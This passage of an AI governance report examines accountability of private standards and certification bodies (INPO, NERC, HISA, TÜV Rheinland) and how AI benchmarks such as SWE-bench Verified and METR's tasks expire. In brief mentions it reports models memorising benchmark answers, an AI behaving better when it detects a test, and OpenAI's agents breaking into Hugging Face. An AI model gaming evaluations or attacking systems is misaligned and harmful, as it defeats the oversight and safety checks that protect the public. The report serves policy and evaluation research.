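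It is hard to decide who must explain a failure when several organisations were involved. Suppose a model that passed an audit helps criminals to shut down a hospital. The developer can say that it met the standard, the auditor that it had agreed to check only internal controls, the committee that its text was voluntary, and the legislators that they had left the details to experts. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and each intermediary adds to it. One solution is to hold an organisation responsible as a whole, without working out which member did what. The US Supreme Court did this when it held ASME, an engineering society, liable for damages over a letter its volunteers had arranged.

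### INPO's reports and the public

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reports it had received from INPO. The reports described significant safety events and their causes, not plant ratings. INPO relied on candid comments from plant employees to write them, and gave them to the NRC on condition that it would not pass them on without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request, citing the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information.

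The dispute lasted eight years. Courts then treated information as confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In 1991 a three-judge panel asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. This was the right question, but the full court took over the case and decided it on other grounds.

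In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled 7–4 for the NRC, holding that information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not customarily publish it. The majority thought it "a matter of common sense" that people would stop cooperating if the government broke their confidence. That is plausible, and pilots' reluctance to report their mistakes to the FAA supports it, but the court never heard from the employees whose candour it was protecting.

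In her dissent, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, argued that the reports and the NRC's response to them would show the public how well the NRC was doing its job. The NRC had also conceded that it could compel production of the reports. More seriously, the Critical Mass group alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting and dropped the plan when INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. A regulator and an industry body can therefore legally take a subject out of public view by agreeing that the industry will volunteer what the regulator could have demanded.

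The argument that confidentiality encourages candour better justifies withholding what employees tell INPO than withholding what the NRC does about it. The NRC could have published its own responses with the names removed, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

The law has since moved further towards secrecy. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the Supreme Court declined to review the INPO case in 1993 and rejected the older test in 2019, in a case about shops' income from food stamps. SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* records a 6–3 vote on the test's replacement. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. An agency no longer has to show substantial competitive harm, even for information that companies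 were legally required to submit. A frontier developer that gives federal testers its internal results under such an assurance can probably expect them to stay secret, unless Congress requires publication.

### Paying to read the law

People also need access to a standard to tell whether anyone has broken it. Standards organisations often sell their texts, partly to pay for writing them, and legislators then cite these texts in laws that everyone must obey.

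The non-profit Public.Resource.Org asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, saying that free copies would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice set that judgment aside and found an overriding public interest in disclosure (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*). Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money* calls the decision a landmark and explains that the court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law and citizens should not have to pay to read the law.

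The Court left copyright in standards in place. An encyclopedia entry, *Malamud decision*, reports that people can now read some harmonised standards free after registering. Many European standards reproduce texts from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Both organisations sued the Commission in late 2024 to stop it from releasing such material. For AI, the ruling should cover a standard like EN 18286 once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. It doesn't cover drafts, so people get the text only when it is too late to change it.

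US courts have reached a similar result by different reasoning. Three standards organisations, led by ASTM, sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013 for posting standards that federal regulations cite. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that posting them for non-commercial purposes was fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. The organisations had warned that free copies would destroy their income. The judges noted that Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years and that the organisations had no economic analysis showing any harm, while ASTM's sales had grown. The ruling protects people who post a standard, but it does not oblige the government or the standards body to provide a free copy.

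The issue matters less for texts that public bodies write. Anyone can download the EU code of practice or NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, because taxpayers have already paid for them.

### The regulator that can't write the rules

The US electricity grid has the most developed scheme for making a private standards body answer to the state. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, a software fault kept the operators from noticing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The industry's reliability council had standards on these matters but could not enforce them. Congress made such standards compulsory in 2005. The next year the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose the council's successor, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write and enforce them.

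A NERC team drafts each standard, and utilities, large customers and other interested groups vote on it. NERC's board then submits it to FERC, which can approve it, send it back, or order NERC to write a new one on a particular subject. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise and can't write a standard itself. Once FERC has approved a standard, NERC and its regional partners can inspect companies and fine them more than $1 million a day for each violation, subject to FERC's review.

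FERC has used these powers to remove vague language. In January 2008 it approved NERC's first eight compulsory cybersecurity standards but ordered NERC to remove the phrase "reasonable business judgment", which would have let each company decide how far to comply. NERC did so the following year. The AI Act's phrase "judged to be acceptable" has a similar weakness, but no regulator can delete it because it is in the statute itself.

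FERC has also ordered standards on subjects the industry had not addressed. The first order below followed a 2013 attack in which gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation.

| Subject | FERC's order | NERC's proposal | FERC's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attacks on substations | March 2014 | May 2014 | November 2014 |
| Security of suppliers' equipment and software | July 2016 | September 2017 | October 2018 |
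| Monitoring inside control networks | January 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |

NERC took only 11 weeks on the first proposal because FERC had set a 90-day deadline. The other two proposals each took more than a year, and companies then got further time to comply.

The designers of this arrangement also seem to have missed a flaw. FERC could order NERC to propose a standard, but the companies that voted on NERC's drafts could keep rejecting them. FERC objected in 2010, and NERC changed its rules so that its board can submit a FERC-ordered standard without a successful vote. An AI body based on this model should have that power from the start.

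NERC enforces its compulsory standards. In 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. It did not name the company, but journalists identified it as Duke Energy. In 2020 the staff of FERC and NERC decided to stop publishing even redacted notices of these violations, because the details might help attackers. Power companies answer to NERC, and NERC answers to FERC, but customers can see little of this oversight.

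It is harder to say whether the grid is safer, because no known cyberattack caused a major US blackout either before the standards or in their first 15 years.

For AI, the scheme would suit something like the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The companies would still draft the standards, where their knowledge is most useful, and a public commission could reject a weak standard or demand one that is missing. The commission would need engineers who can recognise a weak draft. The companies' current plan does not include a commission.

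### How much public power a private body may hold

US constitutional law limits how far Congress can delegate power to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a replacement law under which producers' boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission approved them. Under the resulting rule, known as the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help exercise federal power only if it is subordinate to a public agency. Judges disagree about how much control the agency must have.

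The current test case concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that Congress created in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could review the rules, but not the policy choices behind them. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this gave the authority unchecked power. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* explains that Congress then gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or change any of the authority's rules, although a rule remains binding unless the FTC acts.

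That mostly settled the argument about writing rules, but not the one about enforcing them. The authority can issue subpoenas, search premises, suspend people and fine them. The FTC can review a penalty only after the authority has investigated the case and imposed the penalty, which the Fifth Circuit thought was too late. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, thought the FTC had enough control because it can write rules on how the authority enforces the law.

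In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider their rulings in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided. That decision allowed a private company to calculate the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies, because a federal agency has the final say. The lower courts still disagreed. The Sixth Circuit upheld the horseracing law in December 2025, but the Fifth Circuit again struck down the authority's enforcement power on 11 June 2026 (Foretek, 2026, *5th Circ. Says FTC Can't Outsource Horse-Racing Enforcement*). Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* adds that the Eighth Circuit had yet to rule again, and predicts that the dispute will return to the Supreme Court. The authority continues to operate, and the FTC still approves its budget. The FTC put the 2026 budget out for public comment before approving it 2–0.

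The Cato Institute also argues, in a brief to the Supreme Court, that people who issue binding federal rules are officers of the United States whatever their employer is called, so the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint them. If the Court accepted that, Congress could still use private experts to draft standards, but it could hardly let an industry choose the board of a body that issues binding rules.

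FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Hassabis suggested as a model for AI, has had similar trouble. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped it from expelling a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision.

A federal scheme for AI would be legally safest if private bodies only drafted and ran the tests, and a government agency approved the tests before they became binding and brought any enforcement action. ARI's plan is close to this. The White House accord raises no delegation problem because it gives nobody public power. The federal delegation doctrine mostly doesn't apply to California's verifiers either, because the state is delegating its own powers and its own constitution governs how it does so.

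A private body placed under an agency answers to whoever controls the agency. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of an FTC commissioner, against the laws that protect the heads of independent agencies from removal. *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality* (Somin, 2026) raises the possibility that the agencies themselves are now unlawful, since Congress created them on the understanding that they would be independent. Even if no court goes that far, the president now has much more control over the people who supervise the horseracing authority, and probably over the commissioners behind NERC and INPO too. Together, the two lines of cases make it fairly clear who is in charge of a private standards body, but they also take away some of its independence.

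### What a certifier can be made to pay for

If the state doesn't catch a mistake, injured people can try to sue the body that made it. Europe's longest test of this concerns breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. PIP saved money by filling many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. At least 300,000 women around the world received its implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month, so the women looked for someone else who could compensate them.

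TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system. EU law requires manufacturers of such devices to hire a private certifier, called a notified body. The AI Act uses the same kind of body for some high-risk systems. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder later admitted telling staff to hide the evidence.

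Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. The German courts referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all the necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. National law decides whether patients can claim damages, and Schmitt lost her case.

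That ruling gives certifiers an incentive to look at very little, because they will then rarely find the evidence that would oblige them to look further. The US Supreme Court had deliberately avoided creating this incentive when it held ASME liable for acts ASME knew nothing about.

French judges were stricter but took a long time to agree:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2013 | A court in Toulon finds TÜV Rheinland liable and awards about 1,700 women €3,000 each as a first payment |
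| 2015 | An appeal court reverses the decision |
| 2017 | The Toulon court awards €3,000 each to a further 20,000 women, or €60 million in total |
| 2018 | France's highest civil court overturns the 2015 decision and orders a new appeal |
| 2021 | The Paris appeal court finds that TÜV Rheinland was negligent |

The 2021 ruling came 11 years after the discovery of the fraud, and experts still had to assess what many of the women were owed. The certifier was responsible for its own lack of vigilance, not for PIP's fraud itself. It says it was also a victim of the fraud and followed the rules in force at the time.

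The EU changed those rules before its courts had settled the claims. A 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. A clear duty like this makes later lawsuits simpler, since a court only has to decide whether the visit took place. California could create a similarly clear duty by setting a minimum depth for audits.

Liability would be less useful against most AI evaluators. TÜV Rheinland is a large company that could afford €60 million. A small non-profit would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims of a serious attack, and the risk of bankruptcy might drive good evaluators out of the field. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary claims, but neither an evaluator nor its insurer could pay for more than a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so protection against one has to come mainly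 from checks before release.

### Four arrangements for AI

On paper, the EU standards bodies are the most accountable of the four in the table below, because the European Commission can refuse to cite a standard, which denies it legal effect. California's agency can withdraw a verifier's designation, but it may never learn whether the verifier's verdicts were right. CAISI faces almost no consequences for a mistaken evaluation that nobody publishes, though it faces serious ones for displeasing its superiors. The White House accord is the weakest because it leaves accountability to the company's own board. None of the four has to explain itself directly to the people its mistakes would harm.

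| Arrangement | Who must explain | To whom | About what | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's managers and its external auditor | A committee of the company's own board | Whether internal controls work | Whatever the board decides; the accord has no penalties |
| California's verifiers under SB 813 | The designated verifier | The Government Operations Agency | Qualifications, methods and independence | Suspension or loss of its designation |
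| CAISSI | The centre's director | The Commerce Department and the White House, and Congress if it asks | Its evaluations and its use of money | Dismissal or a smaller budget |
| EU standards bodies | CEN and CENELEC | The European Commission | Whether the standard accurately reflects the AI Act | The Commission refuses to cite the standard, or withdraws the citation |

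## Can standards keep pace with AI systems?

Even an accountable body can hold developers to a test that no longer measures anything. Some people expect any written standard for frontier AI to end up this way, because models change faster than committees can agree on a text. Hadfield and Clark argue for regulatory markets partly because of this worry. Others think a standard goes out of date only if it describes the wrong things. A good example is aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures, which goes back to the rules for Concorde and still applies to aircraft with far more software.

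### How long standards take

| Event | Time taken | New OpenAI models in that time, at the recent rate | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement of the aviation software standard DO-178B (1992) by DO-178C (2011) | 19 years | 114 | The old text still worked, and the new one needed six years of consensus drafting |
| US grid standard on suppliers' security, from order to enforcement (2016 to 2020) | Just over 4 years | 25 | Drafting and votes took 14 months and the regulator's review 13, then companies had two years to prepare |
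| Founding of INPO after Three Mile Island (1979) | About 9 months | 4 | Utilities feared that another accident would close them all, and needed nobody's approval |
| One OpenAI model to the next (2025 to 2026) | About 2 months | 1 | Developers compete, and no US agency has to approve a release |

The last row is a rough estimate from the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR added results for GPT-5 in August 2025 and for GPT-5.4 in April 2026, with three other OpenAI models in between, making four intervals in about eight months. The log dates METR's measurements, not the releases, and METR skips some models, so the true interval between releases may be shorter.

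The comparison makes committees look a little slower than they are. For most of DO-178B's life, few people thought it needed replacing, and a 2001 volume of clarifications dealt with many of its ambiguities. Power companies had two years to prepare for the grid standard, and faster drafting would not have shortened that period. INPO's founders only had to set up an organisation, which is quicker than agreeing on detailed criteria.

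A new AI model doesn't need a new standard any more than a new airliner does. How long a test stays useful matters more, and in AI that can be a matter of months.

### Two tests that expired in 2026

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real fault in open-source software. A model reads a description of the fault, looks through the code and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in August 2024 from an older benchmark. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the ones that seemed sound.

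On 23 February 2026, 18 months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new review of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 problems. In one, the hidden tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. If no model could pass those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be:

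(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6 per cent

The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so there was very little left to measure. Models could also pass by remembering the answers, because the problems were public. OpenAI found that models from all three companies it tested (itself, Anthropic and Google) could reproduce the wording or the fix for some problems. Google's model needed only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

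METR's test stopped giving reliable measurements of the most capable models because it had too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That month, METR (2026) also warned that its margins of error, historically about a factor of two in each direction, were widening as models reached the top of the test's range. On 8 May, a little over three months after the enlargement, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

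Longer tasks would help, but METR (2026) reports that in March none of its tasks would take a person more than 30 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to make because METR usually pays skilled people to complete each one to find out how long it takes. METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training but can't stop them from becoming too capable for the tasks to measure.

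If a law had named either test, a developer could have kept complying after the test's creator stopped trusting the results. Even an up-to-date test takes time to run. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model, partly because its software breaks and people have to check for cheating.

### Principles that become rules

A broad legal duty stays current longer than a requirement to run a specific test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that legislators start with principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, and make them more specific as good practice emerges. Meanwhile, regulators would closely monitor how developers comply and urgently hire people who can judge whether developers are doing enough.

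Some duties can be detailed from the start. Schuett and colleagues would decide how detailed to make each duty by asking how well anyone understands the risk, whether a known precaution reduces it, who has the relevant knowledge and how often the text will need changing. Regulators already know fairly well what information to request, so reporting duties can be specific. Testing duties should stay general, because the methods are immature and a developer's own staff usually know best how to bring out a model's full abilities. Security duties belong somewhere in between. The EU code of practice later followed much the same pattern.

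Detailed rules are also easier to cheat. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and pollute less during the test. An AI model might likewise behave better when it detects a test, and a fixed, published test is easier to detect.

When regulation relies on principles, a developer can't be sure in advance that it has done enough, and the regulator has to decide each case separately and may treat companies inconsistently. Schuett and colleagues think that a handful of rich developers can cope with this, which seems right. Their assumption that judging a safety practice is significantly easier than specifying one is more doubtful. METR could not settle on a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a regulator with less expertise could easily have accepted whichever figure the developer preferred.

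This approach also doesn't force anyone to make the principles more specific. A duty can stay vague for years, and developers may prefer that. US nuclear regulation even moved the other way, from detailed rules towards principles, starting in the 1990s, because the rules had been burdensome and had not prevented Three Mile Island. But the first nuclear regulators could write detailed rules early because they knew more about reactors than the industry did, whereas AI regulators know less about AI systems than developers do.

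### Safety cases

Under another approach, the developer chooses its own tests but has to explain why the results show that the model is safe enough. This explanation, called a safety case, is common in British nuclear power, offshore oil and railways. An independent reviewer looks for weaknesses in it before a regulator or company board decides whether to approve the model. The model is presumed unsafe, so it is not approved if the developer's argument is poor.

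*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a safety case might contain. The developer states how it will release the model and what "safe enough" means. The paper's example of "safe enough" is a chance below one in ten million a year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people, though nobody can yet measure such a chance for AI. The developer then lists the abilities a model would need to cause such an event and presents tests showing that the model lacks them. The case also allows for a year of improvements in the tools and prompts that people use with the model. Once the improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

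A regulation that requires a safety case doesn't have to name any test. When a benchmark stops being informative, the developer must find better evidence or its safety case fails. This is an advantage over a fixed rule, because the regulator doesn't have to notice the problem first.

Good evidence for safety cases may not exist. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that a model is incapable of serious harm. Developers of the most advanced models can hardly argue this about cyberattacks any more, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They now have to show that their safeguards will hold, or that the model won't misuse its abilities. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues wrote that no well-established methods existed for supporting either argument. They concluded that developers should not release sufficiently dangerous models until such methods exist.

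A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and treated the work as paperwork. Practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for this.

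Reviewing safety cases properly takes a lot of skilled work, and several developers may each release a new model every couple of months. Buhl and colleagues suggest reserving safety cases for the most advanced models. Regulators could turn what they learn from these cases into ordinary rules for later models with similar abilities.

### Specifications that change below a stable standard

Roberts and Ziosi propose keeping a formal standard fairly stable while a faster organisation revises the specifications below it. For example, the standard might require developers to test their models for dangerous cyber capability, with safeguards off, using a current method. The specification would name the method, and its editors could replace that method every few months without reopening the standard.

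If a regulation required developers to follow a specific standard, they would know exactly what to do, and reviewers could easily check that they had done it. However, a US federal regulation that incorporates an outside standard normally covers only the edition that the agency approved. To make a new edition binding, the agency has to amend the regulation. It could instead recognise the latest edition in guidance, as the FAA does with DO-178C, but developers would then be free to use another method.

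Frequent revision also leaves less time for objections. Large developers can afford to send people to every meeting, while a consumer group or a small company may miss the change that matters most to it. Results from different editions of a standard are also hard to compare. When METR expanded its collection of tasks, its estimates for the same models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation. A developer could pass under one edition and fail under the next without changing its model.

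The editors should therefore decide in advance what would justify retiring a test, such as evidence that models have been exposed to the answers. They should also state which requirements apply until a replacement is ready. Requiring a safety case in the meantime would be sensible, because otherwise a developer could release a model without any valid test.

### One requirement in three forms

Suppose the law requires developers to test for dangerous cyber capability before release. A developer asks its new model to take over a practice copy of a hospital's network. The model fails on its only attempt, and the developer releases it.

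An attacker can try as often as they like. If the model succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts, a single attempt will miss the danger nine times out of ten. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is much higher:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The table shows how far a reviewer could object to this test, and to two other faults, under each form of the requirement.

| | Principle | Safety case | Detailed specification |
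|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Use adequate methods to test for dangerous cyber capability | Show, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of serious cyberattacks | Make ten attempts on each of 20 listed networks, with safeguards off |
| The developer made only one attempt | Can reject, but has to show that one is too few | Can reject the evidence as too weak | Can reject at once |
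| The model saw the practice network in training | Can reject, if the reviewer finds out | Can reject unless the developer has ruled this out | Can't reject unless the specification requires a check |
| The test left out a dangerous kind of attack | Can reject, but the developer may reply that its test was normal practice | Can reject, because the argument has a gap | Can't reject until the next edition |

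A fairly junior inspector could apply the specification, which is best at catching ordinary carelessness and worst at catching problems its editors didn't foresee. Even the number of attempts is a judgement, because ten attempts would still miss this model about a third of the time. The editors would need to require 29 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

A safety case gives the reviewer the most ways to object, but only a reviewer who understands cyberattacks will find the gap in the argument. The principle depends even more on the reviewer, because the developer doesn't have to set out its reasoning. For frontier models, it seems best to combine a short specification that sets the minimum for every developer with a safety case that covers whatever the specification leaves out.

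### Whether faster work kept its quality

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that people can write or replace AI tests quickly without making them worse. In the clearest case, OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder set of tests, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

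The best score on the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of these problems are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. A score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 passes, so even on the lower count the best model must have passed some broken problems:

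587 − (731 − 200) = 56

At least 56 of its passes are therefore weak evidence of its ability. Some tests were so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass, while others rejected correct ones.

Speed was probably not the main cause of the faults. SWE-bench Verified had faults too, although three engineers had checked every problem. Both sets reuse tests that programmers wrote to check a particular change to their software, and such tests are often poorly suited to benchmarks. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write problems specifically for testing models, which will probably be slower. It also says AI makes faults in benchmarks easier to find. That should speed up checking, although the engineers found more broken problems than the agents' review did.

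METR's record is more encouraging. It published its enlarged collection of tasks on 29 January 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements on 3 March. A formal standards committee would have struggled to make such a correction within five weeks. METR also recorded the change in its public log, where anyone who had used the earlier figures could see it.

The faster European procedures are too new to judge, because the first AI standard and the Commission's power to enforce the duties behind the code both date from summer 2026. The guidance the US nuclear industry wrote in five months after Fukushima is still a better precedent for fast work.
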